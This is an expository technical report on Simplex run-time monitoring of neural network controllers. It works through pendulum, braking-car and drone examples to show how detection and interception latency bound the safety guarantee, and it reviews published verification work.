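# Simplex monitoring of neural network controllers and the latency its safety guarantee depends on

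## The Simplex design and why neural controllers need it

A Simplex architecture lets a controller that nobody can fully verify run a physical machine. That controller is in control most of the time, while a small monitor checks the machine's state. When the machine nears an unsafe state, the monitor switches to a simpler controller that engineers trust. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, a family of methods that keep an untrusted component safe by supervising it in operation. The simpler controller can keep the machine safe only if it takes over early enough.

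### The control loop and the network inside it

The usual teaching example of feedback control is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven cart and balanced upright. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how to keep the rod from falling by constantly measuring its angle and using the measurement to choose the cart's acceleration. Sensors take readings, and a computer uses them to estimate the state, meaning the few numbers that determine what happens next (here the rod's angle and how fast it is turning, plus the cart's position and speed). The controller is the rule that maps the state to a command, and the actuator, here the cart's motor, carries out the command. The loop repeats at a fixed interval, called the control period, and between updates the motor usually keeps applying the last command it received.

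A neural network can serve as the controller. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The result can outperform a hand-designed controller but is very hard to certify. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it happens about once in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Testing cannot establish so low a rate, because a thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 114 years to log even one billion hours. Certification would therefore require proof. Researchers have proved properties of some network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

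Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, also distrust neural networks for two specific reasons, which are inputs unlike anything in the training data and adversarial attacks, small deliberate changes to an input that produce a confident wrong output. They design the system assuming the network is untrustworthy.

Their second complaint is about timing, which matters just as much here. A correct command can be wrong by the time it arrives, because the rod has moved. The software frameworks and graphics processors that run neural networks are designed for good average speed and provide little assurance about the slowest case. A graphics processor cuts the average response time but makes individual delays more variable. Running several networks on one accelerator makes this worse, because they compete for the same caches, buses and memory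 banks.

### The parts, their names and where they came from

Simplex consists of a neural controller, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. The neural controller is normally in control. The backup controller is simpler and usually slower or more cautious, and it computes commands continuously so that one is always ready. The monitor reads the state, and in some designs the neural controller's proposed command too, and selects which controller's command the switch sends to the actuator. A large part of the appeal is that engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the safety proof, because the monitor in the basic design doesn't use any information about the network's internals.

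Names differ from paper to paper. For example, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, who put a reinforcement-learning controller on a delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), use different terms from other groups.

| Part | Hobbs and colleagues | Nesti and colleagues | Jäger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller | primary controller | high-performance controller | high-performance controller |
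| Backup controller | backup or safety controller | safe controller | high-assurance controller |
| Monitor | boundary monitor and decision logic | safety monitor | decision module |

The term "baseline controller" is ambiguous. Many Simplex papers use it for the backup, but Hobbs and colleagues list it among the names that earlier work gave to the untrusted controller.

The Simplex design predates concerns about neural network controllers. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe it as a technology from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for changing control software while the system is running. The untrusted component was the new version of the software. In a companion paper, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design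 to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha, a member of that group, made the general argument in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The rival idea at the time was diversity, which meant writing several versions of a program independently and hoping they would not all fail together. According to seminar slides by Foo, Sha showed that splitting a development budget among versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that can keep the critical functions going matters more. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation whose committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

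This argument applies to any complex controller, including one that isn't a neural network. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, was discussing conventional software when it called formal verification of all control software "often impractical". Learned controllers can fill the same role, and Nesti and colleagues trace Simplex's use from controller testing and live upgrades through security to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

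### Safe, recoverable, and the line in between

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch. "Switch when the machine is unsafe" is useless, because by then it is too late.

The switching rule uses two sets of states and a threshold. The safe set contains all acceptable states; for the pendulum, this could be every state with the rod within 15° of upright. The recoverable set is a smaller set, containing the safe states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. The trigger threshold is a limit inside the recoverable set, and the monitor switches to the backup controller when the state crosses it.

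The pendulum shows why the first two regions differ. Take a light rod of length $L$ with a weight at the tip, leaning by a small angle $\theta$, on a cart that accelerates at $a$ towards the lean. With $g$ for gravity, the motion follows

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\theta - a}{L}.$$

The lean and the speed of falling combine into one number, $z = \theta + \dot\theta/\omega$, where $\omega = \sqrt{g/L}$. It satisfies $\dot z = \omega\,(z - a/g)$, where $a$ is the cart's acceleration. If the motor can accelerate the cart at most at $A$, then once $z$ exceeds $A/g$, it grows under any command and the rod falls. Below $A/g$, full acceleration still brings the rod back.

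With a half-metre rod and a motor good for 2 m/s², the limit on $z$ is 11.7°. A rod leaning 5° and falling outwards at 20° per second has $z$ = 9.5°, and a backup controller can save it. A rod leaning by the same 5° and falling at 40° per second has $z$ = 14°. It is well inside the safe set and already lost. (This ignores the length of the track, which shrinks the recoverable set further.)

The recoverable set also depends on the backup controller. The 11.7° limit assumes a backup that can use the motor's full strength. A gentler backup that uses at most half has a limit of 5.8°, so it could not recover the rod from 9.5°. Hobbs and colleagues use "viability kernel" for the largest set in which an admissible controller could keep the system. They call the acceptable states the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for what this report calls the recoverable set, so "safe set" refers to different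 regions in different papers.

For most machines, nobody can write down the recoverable set exactly. A common substitute is a region defined by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that always falls while the backup controller is in charge. The region contains the states where this quantity is below a suitable level, and the system cannot leave it under the backup. Nesti and colleagues note that this region is always a subset of the states from which the backup can stabilise the system, so the method errs on the side of caution. Stabilising the system does not guarantee safety, however. Jäger and colleagues describe a robot that returns stably to its path but hits an obstacle while oscillating around it. They remove from the stable region every state that breaks a safety rule, then require that the backup can keep the system inside what remains.

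Instead of using a stored map, the monitor can simulate. At each step it runs a model of the backup controller forward from the current or predicted state and checks that the simulated machine stays safe until it reaches a small region known to be harmless, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach and the use of a stored region the explicit approach. Simulation scales better to complicated machines and copes with a changing environment. However, it requires computation in the control loop that the explicit approach does during design, which takes up time, and longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise. Simulation also makes it possible to use an unverified backup, because the monitor can check each recovery the backup proposes. If a new proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed.

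All of this depends on a model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics, so the original Simplex design may not work. If a pendulum's motor loses half its strength, the recoverable set shrinks, but the monitor's stored limit stays the same.

### One switch from start to finish

Suppose the pendulum's monitor triggers when $z$ exceeds 8°. The rod is leaning slightly, and the network, given a reading unlike those in its training, drives the cart the wrong way. $z$ passes 8° just after the sensors have taken a sample, so the monitor cannot detect the crossing until the next sample, which may be almost a full control period away. The monitor then evaluates $z$ from the new state, finds it over the limit and decides to switch. The time from the crossing to that decision is the detection latency.

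The rod keeps falling while the switch replaces the network's command with the backup's, the new command travels to the motor, and the motor reverses its force. The interception latency is the time from the monitor's decision until the backup's command acts on the machine. Throughout both intervals, the network's current or most recent command still drives the cart. If $z$ is still below 11.7° when the motor responds, the backup controller brings the rod upright. Otherwise the switch comes too late, even though the monitor's decision was correct.

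The strip between 8° and 11.7° exists to absorb this delay, and safety holds only while the total delay stays within a latency budget. A wider strip is safer, but it leaves the network a smaller range to operate in, and the backup takes over in situations the network would have handled. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot, asked about an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

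A monitor can gain time by looking ahead. Jäger and colleagues describe a monitor that predicts where the network's proposed command would take the robot within one control period, and switches if that predicted state is outside the permitted region. This helps only to the extent that the prediction is accurate and the check is fast.

Computing time contributes to both latencies, so a safety proof needs an upper limit on it. A program's worst-case execution time is a proven upper limit on how long it can take on given hardware. The longest observed run can't serve as this limit, because a later run may take longer. Nesti and colleagues warn that designers must characterise the end-to-end delay of a Simplex system precisely, because it can endanger stability.

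A Simplex design must also specify when the neural network regains control after the safety controller takes over. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, while a latched monitor waits for a separate release condition, which may be a fixed time, a particular resting state or a human's approval. Returning control too soon can make the two controllers alternate, and this switching can destabilize the system even when each controller is stable alone.

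### Switching compared with filtering

Simplex replaces the network's command entirely or leaves it alone. Another branch of run-time assurance corrects the command by degrees. Hobbs and colleagues describe the main version, the active set invariance filter. At every step it looks for the command closest to the one the neural controller wanted, subject to a condition of the form

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

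where $h$ measures how far inside the permitted region the state is and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The state may approach the boundary, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as it gets there.

On the pendulum, with $h = A/g - z$ and $\alpha(h) = \omega h$, the condition becomes $a \ge 2gz - A$ for a rod leaning one way. When the rod is upright and still, the filter allows every command the motor can execute. At $z$ = 5.8° it forbids only accelerations away from the lean. At 8°, where the Simplex monitor would have removed the network from control, the filter requires at least 0.74 m/s² towards the lean but otherwise leaves the choice to the network. It requires full acceleration only at 11.7°.

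The filter's claimed advantage is that it intervenes gradually and changes no more than it must, whereas a switch can chatter, flipping back and forth near the threshold, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. But the filter requires more mathematics inside the trusted part, because it needs derivatives of the dynamics and has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. One form needs no backup controller, though Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping one in case the optimisation finds no solution. Supporters of Simplex answer that simple switching logic and a preplanned recovery are easier to verify, and designers can reduce chatter by setting the limit for switching back some way inside the limit for switching over.

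Hobbs and colleagues tested Simplex monitors and optimisation-based filters on a simulated vehicle heading for a wall, with ten updates a second and a primary controller that always commanded full acceleration. The vehicle used much the same range of positions and speeds with either approach, though the filters were slightly more conservative. The model included no disturbances and no delay beyond the update period, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach tolerates delay better. A filter's optimisation must also finish in time on every cycle, so its solver needs a known worst-case execution time, as a Simplex monitor's check does.

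## Why safety depends on latency, worked through for a braking car

The pendulum's monitor triggered at 8° although the backup could have recovered the rod from up to 11.7°, and the strip between those angles allowed for delay. A car driving towards a wall needs the same kind of strip, and its width is easier to calculate. A neural controller chooses the car's acceleration. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can until the car stops. The safe set contains every state in which the car has not touched the wall, and the recoverable set contains every state from which full braking would stop it in time.

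### The argument as an induction

The monitor repeats one check for as long as the car drives. Each time, it works out the reachable set, meaning all the states the car could be in at any moment up to a time $T$ from now, over every command the neural controller could give and every disturbance the designers allow for. The check passes only if all of those states are recoverable. With $x$ for the current state and $R$ for the recoverable set, the condition is

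$$\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,T]}(x) \subseteq R.$$

If the check passes, the neural controller stays in charge until the next one. If it fails, the monitor hands over to the backup.

$T$ must be at least as long as the time from one check until the outcome of the next check acts on the car. If it is, safety follows by induction. The car starts in a recoverable state and each step leaves it in one, so it is always in a recoverable state.

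The claim holds at the start if the car sets off in a state that passes the check. After a passed check, the car stays inside the reachable set until the next check's outcome takes effect, so it remains recoverable whatever the neural controller does. If the next check passes, the same reasoning applies from the new state. If it fails, the backup takes over while the car is still recoverable and, by the definition of a recoverable state, keeps it safe from then on. The neural controller regains control only when a later check passes, and the same reasoning then applies again.

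When a check fails, the backup can still stop the car because the previous check passed, and that assurance holds only for $T$ after that check. The failed check shows only that the neural controller could have taken the car out of the recoverable set within $T$.

$T$ limits only the time between decisions, and a proof by induction covers a trip of any length. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, complain that tools for verifying a network together with the machine it controls usually cover only a few seconds of operation, which is little use for cruise control.

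### What the argument assumes

The conclusion depends on six premises.

- The car starts in a state that passes the check. No controller can rescue a car that sets off too close to the wall.
- The model of the car is correct. In particular, the neural controller cannot accelerate harder than the model allows, and the brakes are at least as strong as the model assumes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system deviates from it significantly.
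- Disturbances stay within the bounds that went into the reachable set. On a road this includes the obstacle itself. A pedestrian who steps out inside the braking distance breaks the guarantee, however good the monitor is.
- The monitor's estimate of the state is true. If the estimate has a known maximum error, the check can cover every state consistent with the reading. An error that the monitor cannot detect, such as a fault in a camera it shares with the neural controller, is a harder problem.
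- The backup controller is sound, meaning that it really does keep the car safe from every state in the recoverable set.
- The total delay is at most $T$.

The delay depends on clocks, processors, cables and brake hydraulics. The car's equations of motion include none of these, so a proof about the motion can be correct even if the delay it assumes is wrong.

### What the delay consists of

Latency is measured from when the sensors capture the state for the last check that passed to when the backup's command acts on the car. The durations in this table are invented to show how the parts add up.

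| Part of $T$ | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The car drives on until the sensors next capture its state | 100 ms |
| Sensing | Software turns raw readings into a position and a speed | 30 ms |
| Computing | The monitor evaluates the check | 20 ms |
| Switching | The switch selects the backup's command and sends it to the brakes | 5 ms |
| Actuator response | Brake pressure builds up to full braking | 150 ms |

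In the worst case, the car crosses the trigger threshold just after a measurement that passed the monitor's check. Waiting for the next measurement, sensing and computing then take 150 ms, which is the detection latency. Switching controllers and building up brake pressure add an interception latency of 155 ms, for a total of 305 ms. This total is cautious because it counts the whole build-up of brake pressure as lost time, even though the car starts to slow down before the build-up is complete.

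Every entry has to be a maximum, because a sum of averages would understate the delay in the slow cases that the guarantee must cover. The maxima will rarely coincide, so their sum usually overstates the delay. The breakdown also shows which changes would reduce the delay most. Here, checking twice as often would cut it by 50 ms, compared with 10 ms for a processor twice as fast.

Designers can use the condition to set either the trigger threshold or the latency budget. If they know the hardware, they find $T$ first and place the threshold far enough inside the recoverable set to cover it. For example, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), designers using Net-Simplex, a variant for control loops that run over a data network, assume a bound on the delay the connection introduces and design the recovery region to match. If something else fixes the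 threshold, such as the length of a corridor or a customer's refusal to accept early interventions, the latency budget is the largest $T$ for which the check still passes, and the engineers have to build a system that stays within it.

### The numbers for the wall

Let the car approach at speed $v$. The neural controller can accelerate it at up to $a$, and the backup can brake it at $b$. The worst that can happen during the delay is full acceleration, which carries the car $vT + aT^2/2$ closer to the wall and raises its speed to $v + aT$. Stopping from a speed $u$ takes a distance of $u^2/(2b)$. The check therefore passes only if the distance $d$ to the wall satisfies

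$$d \ge vT + \frac{aT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

For $v$ = 10 m/s, $a$ = 2 m/s² and $b$ = 5 m/s², the required distance is 10 m if the backup acts instantly, 12.9 m with a delay of 0.2 s and 17.4 m with a delay of 0.5 s.

Rearranging the right-hand side separates the braking distance from the cost of the delay:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)\left(vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}\right).$$

The second bracket is the distance the car covers before the brakes act. The factor in front of it is 1.4 in this example because every metre of full acceleration adds 0.4 m to the braking distance. A designer who forgot the acceleration and divided 5 m of spare distance by 10 m/s would get a latency budget of half a second.

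The true figure is smaller. Suppose the last check that passed found the car 15 m from the wall. Setting the required distance equal to 15 m gives $10 + 14T + 1.4T^2 = 15$, so the latency budget is about 0.345 s. A careful designer would round this down, because 0.35 s needs 15.07 m. The 305 ms delay from the table fits within the budget. If the checking rate drops from ten per second to five, the delay grows to 405 ms and the car needs 15.9 m, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the neural controller, the backup and the brakes are unchanged.

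With a delay of half a second, the same car covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s before the brakes act. It then needs 12.1 m to stop but has only 9.75 m left, so it hits the wall at about 4.8 m/s, or 17 km/h.

The budget also depends heavily on the other premises. This table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the wall 15 m away.

| Changed assumption | Latency budget |
|---|---|
| None | 0.345 s |
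| The distance reading may be 0.5 m too long | 0.31 s |
| The speed reading may be 0.5 m/s too low | 0.26 s |
| The neural controller can accelerate at 4 m/s² | 0.26 s |
| The brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 0.16 s |
| The car is travelling at 12 m/s | 0.035 s |
| The brakes manage only 3 m/s² | none |

A wet road that weakens the brakes by a fifth reduces the latency budget more than a neural controller with twice the acceleration does. At 12 m/s almost none of the budget is left, because the braking distance alone is 14.4 m. A real monitor therefore compares the distance with a limit that depends on speed, and a latency budget is of little use without the speed and braking strength it assumes.

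### A machine-checked version

The algebra above can be done by hand, but hand arguments about moving systems tend to miss cases. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved the same braking rule with a computer checking every step. Their vehicle uses the Simplex design under different names: a nominal controller, which could be trained by reinforcement learning, and a safety controller that either passes on the requested acceleration or replaces it with full braking.

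They modeled the car as a hybrid program, which mixes discrete steps, such as a controller's decision, with continuous motion described by differential equations. Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving claims about every possible run of such a program, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Their program repeats a loop any number of times. On each pass, the surroundings set the position where the car must stop, the nominal controller requests an acceleration, the safety controller decides, and the car moves for at most time $T$.

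The requested acceleration is an arbitrary number within the vehicle's limits, so the proof applies to every controller that respects those limits, however it works internally. The duration is also arbitrary, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. The stopping position may change on every pass, but only to places where full braking would still suffice, so the model excludes cases where a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop.

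A proof about a loop in KeYmaera X needs a loop invariant, a property that is true before and after each pass. Selvaraj and colleagues used $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, which is the recoverable set of the wall example. To complete the induction, they had to prove that the starting conditions imply the invariant, that one pass of the loop preserves it, and that it implies the car never moves at or beyond the critical position. Because $a$, $b$ and $T$ remain symbols, a single proof covers all their positive values.

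Their second design shows why the reachable set has to include every moment up to $T$. The first design always assumes the worst acceleration, so at 10 m/s and with $T$ = 0.2 s it requires 12.9 m even when the controller is already slowing the car. Selvaraj and colleagues worry that frequent hard braking by the safety controller will put users off. The second design is more permissive because it uses the acceleration the nominal controller actually requests, which lowers the requirement to 12 m if the car is coasting and to 11.2 m if it is braking at 2 m/s².

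Substituting the requested acceleration into the formula gives an unsafe result. Take a car moving at 2 m/s, 0.45 m from a wall, with a $T$ of 1 s and a controller that requests braking at 4 m/s². Full braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car in 0.4 m, so the state is recoverable. The formula also gives 0.4 m, so the check passes. But braking at 4 m/s² takes 0.5 m, so the car hits the wall after about a third of a second. The error arises because the formula lets the speed fall below zero, which puts the car back at its starting point after one second, rolling backwards.

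Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the check by treating separately the case in which the car stops within $T$. They also found that KeYmaera X can prove the faulty version if the model includes a test of the car's state only at the end of an interval of exactly $T$. That proof would be valid because the model would include no test at the moment of the crash.

The permissive check is also harder to adjust for delays. It treats the requested acceleration as beginning at once, but on a real car the previous command still acts for part of the interval, so the calculation has to include both commands. With the worst-case check, an engineer can add the sensing and actuator delays to $T$, because full acceleration already covers any previous command.

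Some verified designs leave out latency. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues also used KeYmaera X in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, for a network meant to drive an off-road army vehicle. They assumed that control is instantaneous and can change at any time, such as when the vehicle reaches the boundary of its safe region. In the wall example, this means a threshold at 10 m and a latency budget of zero. They call this a simplifying assumption for a first iteration, and anyone who used their result on a real vehicle would have to add a margin for latency.

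### Two neural networks on a simulated highway

A moving car ahead makes the problem more realistic. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a neural network that drives in a single highway lane, a shared case study for the ABZ 2025 conference. They first proved the safety of a control envelope, a rule that specifies the allowed commands in each state without choosing among them. Then they tested whether trained networks stayed inside it.

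The envelope compares two stopping points. Let $x$ and $v$ be the position and speed of the network's car, and $x_o$ and $v_o$ those of the car in front, both of length $L$. If the network chooses acceleration $a$ and the car will still be moving after $T$, the choice is safe when the cars do not already overlap and

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)\left(vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}\right) + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o}.$$

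The left side is the wall formula, including its term for the distance added by delay, and the right side is the point where the car in front would stop. To cover the worst case, the envelope uses the weakest braking its own car is sure to deliver, $b$, and the strongest braking possible for the car in front, $b_o$. If both cars travel at 10 m/s, with $T$ = 0.2 s, $a$ = 2 m/s², $b$ = 5 m/s² and $b_o$ = 8 m/s², they need about 6.6 m between bumpers. If the front car's brakes are also limited to 5 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 2.9 m, all of which is due to latency.

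The rule has two other cases. If the network already commands braking of at least $b$, the delay term disappears. If the chosen braking will stop the car within $T$, the rule uses that stopping point instead. When the network's choice satisfies none of the conditions, a fallback brakes. Prebet and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions for as long as the car drives, and they proved a mirrored rule for a faster car approaching from behind. The reaction time and braking power may vary within their bounds during the trip. Their invariant requires a margin for the full $T$ just after a decision and for less time as the interval runs out.

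The agents supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. In the specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. The supplied agents instead raised or lowered a target speed, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by lowering its target to 15 m/s and accelerating. The proof did not apply to such a car, so before testing, Prebet and colleagues trained a network whose actions matched the specification.

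They then used a verification tool to search for recoverable states in which the network picked a forbidden action, and ran simulations from some of them. The first network had almost 15,000 regions of such states. It crashed 538 times in ordinary simulated traffic, and braking would have avoided every crash. They traced the failure to training, in which the car ahead rarely braked hard and the controlled car's brakes always worked at full strength.

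The researchers trained a second, smaller network in harsher traffic, where cars began emergency stops at random, and assumed full braking power throughout. In 1,000 test runs behind a braking car, the car it controlled never crashed, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find all unsafe regions | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
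| Crashes found behind a car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

These counts are good evidence against trusting a clean test record, because the network had completed a thousand runs without a crash and would still crash in thousands of states. They are not crash rates, since the simulations started from states that the verifier had already picked out as dangerous. They also do not show that the second network drives worse than the first, because the two searches used different assumptions.

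Some of the second network's crashes came from the simulator. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator moves the cars forward in small time steps, and with finer steps the crashes under full braking disappeared. In almost all of those cases, the car still crashed under the network's own command.

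The proved envelope also worked as a run-time monitor for the first network. Prebet and colleagues compared the bare network with two protected versions over 1,000 runs from recoverable starting states. One version replaced any forbidden action with the fallback, as a Simplex monitor does. The other, a shield, chose the allowed action that the network rated highest. The bare network crashed in 99.6% of runs when the car ahead braked hard and the following car's brakes were at their weakest. Neither protected version crashed. The average training score, which is higher for better driving, rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with either kind of protection. The shield left the network a little more freedom, letting the car coast in 6.3% of time steps, while the fallback version never did.

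The absence of crashes is an experimental result, and the proof does not fully apply to the simulator. The monitor ran as an ordinary Python program, without the verified translation into machine code that the method offers. The shield should also check that the surroundings behave as the model assumes, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the check. They also widened the range of permitted speeds because the simulator occasionally produced values outside its own limits.

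### What the proof leaves to the engineer

Neither driving proof establishes how long a real controller takes. In Selvaraj and colleagues' model, sensing and deciding are instantaneous, and time passes only while the car moves. $T$ is the longest gap between decisions, so an engineer must add the time for sensing, computing, switching and braking. Prebet and colleagues assume, without proving it in the theorem prover, that the software around the network manages the clock correctly and that no more than $T$ has passed since the last decision.

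The values in published examples don't help either. The cruise-control example in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses $T$ = 0.1 s, which was chosen for the verification, not measured on a car. The response time in the highway simulator is also a setting. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a different monitor for the same case study in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. They explain that the response time follows from how often the driving agent acts, and warn that if the monitor observes the road too rarely, its correction may come too late.

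Bombarda and colleagues also mention that at high speed the safe distance can exceed the 200 m range within which the simulated car sees other vehicles, even if the response time is almost zero. A car at 40 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 267 m to stop. They leave their monitor inactive when no car is in view, on the grounds that it is not needed. That is sound only if the car is slow enough to stop within 200 m. Otherwise a stationary vehicle could first appear when it is already too close for the car to stop, however quickly the monitor responds.

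On a real car, the engineer has to bound each part of the delay separately. The schedule limits the wait for the next check if the operating system reliably keeps to it. The engineer also needs a worst-case execution time for the computation, and tests of the brakes in cold and wet conditions and when worn. A stalled check returns no result, so it cannot trigger the backup in time. A separate timer can hand over to the backup whenever a passed check fails to arrive on schedule, and the timer's own delay then counts towards $T$.

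Keeping $T$ as a symbol makes the threshold easy to correct. If tests show that the brakes take 250 ms to respond instead of 150 ms, the engineer puts 405 ms into the formula and moves the threshold from 14.4 m to 15.9 m without a new proof. Changes that nobody connects with the safety case, such as a camera with a longer exposure or a second program on the monitor's processor, are more dangerous because they lengthen the delay while the threshold stays the same. The wait between checks is the easiest part of the delay to fix in advance because designers choose it. SOTER, a framework for drones, allows for this wait by checking two periods ahead.

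## Drones under SOTER: checking two periods ahead

The driving proofs left $T$ as a symbol for engineers to fill in. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) instead made the checking period part of the program. SOTER is a programming framework for robots, and its test case was a drone patrolling a city. A SOTER program consists of nodes, small programs that each run at a fixed interval, read the latest messages from other nodes and send out a result. To protect an untrusted controller, the programmer declares a module that pairs it with a backup controller and specifies the checking period, $\Delta$. The compiler then generates a monitor that runs once every $\Delta$.

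In a sample declaration, the untrusted controller runs every 10 ms, the backup every 60 ms and the monitor every 150 ms. The programmer also supplies two yes-or-no functions. The monitor switches to the backup if the first function finds that the system could leave the recoverable set within $2\Delta$. The second tests whether the system is far enough inside the set for the untrusted controller to take over again. Both functions depend on the monitor's period, $\Delta$, so a programmer who changes it from 150 ms to 300 ms must also recompute them.

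As in the proofs for the car, the untrusted controller is a black box, and the theory requires knowing only the full range of commands it could issue.

### When a module is well-formed

Let $R$ be the set of states the system must never leave, and let $S$ be a smaller region inside it, which Desai and colleagues call "safer". A module is well-formed if it meets five conditions.

- The monitor runs every $\Delta$, and both controllers run at least that often.
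- Both controllers send commands to the same outputs, so either can replace the other.
- From any state in $R$, the backup controller keeps the system in $R$ for as long as it is in charge.
- From any state in $R$, the backup eventually brings the system into $S$ and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$.
- From any state in $S$, no commands whatsoever can take the system out of $R$ within $2\Delta$.

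Because the backup must be able to hold the system inside $R$, $R$ is a recoverable set, although Desai and colleagues call it the safe set. The last condition, in symbols, is

$$\mathrm{Reach}_{[0,2\Delta]}(S) \subseteq R.$$

The system has to stay in $S$ for a full $\Delta$ because the monitor only samples the state. A drone that crossed $S$ faster could enter and leave between two checks, and the monitor would never return control. The safety proof doesn't need this condition, so the drone would still be safe without it, but the backup might fly it permanently.

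A compiler can easily check the timing condition because this only requires comparing numbers in the program. The conditions on the backup and on $S$ require reachability calculations, which Desai and colleagues leave to outside tools.

### Why one period is too short

Desai and colleagues describe the typical Simplex monitor as running every $\Delta$ and checking whether the system could become unsafe within $\Delta$. That lookahead is too short if the backup cannot run until its next scheduled time.

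A drone flies towards a wall at 4 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². Its monitor and backup each run every 150 ms. By the braking formula for the car, a look-ahead of 150 ms requires 2.91 m, so the drone passes the check if it is 3 m from the wall. If the neural controller then accelerates fully, the drone is 2.34 m away and moving at 4.75 m/s at the next check. It could still stop in 2.26 m, and the monitor switches to the backup. But if the backup node ran just before the monitor did, it won't run again for 150 ms, and the drone keeps accelerating until then. By that time it is 1.58 m from the wall, moving at 5.5 m/s, and needs about 3 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 3.8 m/s.

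A look-ahead of $2\Delta$ covers both waits. Up to $\Delta$ can pass before the next check, which is the detection latency, and up to another $\Delta$ before the backup's next turn, which is the interception latency. The drone now needs 4.45 m of room to pass the check, so it fails the check while it can still stop.

### The invariant and its proof

The proof is an induction like the one for the braking car. Its invariant depends on which controller is in charge:

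- if the backup is in charge, the system is in $R$;
- if the neural controller is in charge, the system is in $R$ and no commands could take it out within $\Delta$.

SOTER starts every module with the backup in control, so the invariant holds initially if the system is anywhere in $R$. After that, the monitor can make four decisions.

If the monitor leaves the neural controller in charge, it has just verified that the system cannot leave $R$ within $2\Delta$. The next check comes at most $\Delta$ later, so until then the system always needs more than $\Delta$ to leave $R$, as the invariant requires. If the monitor returns control from the backup to the neural controller, the system is in $S$, and the condition on $S$ also guarantees that it cannot leave $R$ within $2\Delta$. If the monitor leaves the backup in charge, the backup keeps the system in $R$.

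The hardest case is a switch from the neural controller to the backup. As with the car, safety after the failed check follows from the invariant that held up to that moment. The system therefore stays in $R$ for another $\Delta$, whatever command is still acting on the drone. The backup's period is at most $\Delta$, so it runs at least once in that time and keeps the system in $R$ from then on.

The monitor must therefore run within $\Delta$ of its last check, and the backup must run within $\Delta$ of the decision to switch. In the formal model, every node runs exactly on schedule and computes instantly, so the $2\Delta$ covers waiting but includes no time for sensing, computing or the response of the motors.

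A module can still have some slack. With the periods in the sample declaration, the backup waits at most 60 ms for its turn. The two waits add up to 210 ms of the 300 ms that the monitor looks ahead, which leaves 90 ms for everything else.

### What a longer period costs

The programmer chooses the period $\Delta$, and Desai and colleagues leave finding the best value to future work. A longer period makes the drone switch to the backup farther from obstacles, so the backup flies more of the route.

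The drone from the wall example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose it flies along a street 4 m wide, with no sideways speed. In the worst case, the neural controller accelerates it sideways for $2\Delta$ and the backup then brakes, so the drone moves $5(2\Delta)^2$ metres towards a wall before it stops moving sideways, with $\Delta$ in seconds. It therefore has to stay at least that far from the walls on both sides.

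| $\Delta$ | Distance needed to a wall ahead at 4 m/s | Width of street left to the neural controller |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 2.45 m | 3.9 m |
| 150 ms | 4.45 m | 3.1 m |
| 300 ms | 8.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 400 ms | 11.2 m | none |

With a period of 400 ms, no position in the street passes the check, and the backup flies its whole length even if the neural controller would have flown it perfectly. (The table treats the drone as a point. A real one has less room.)

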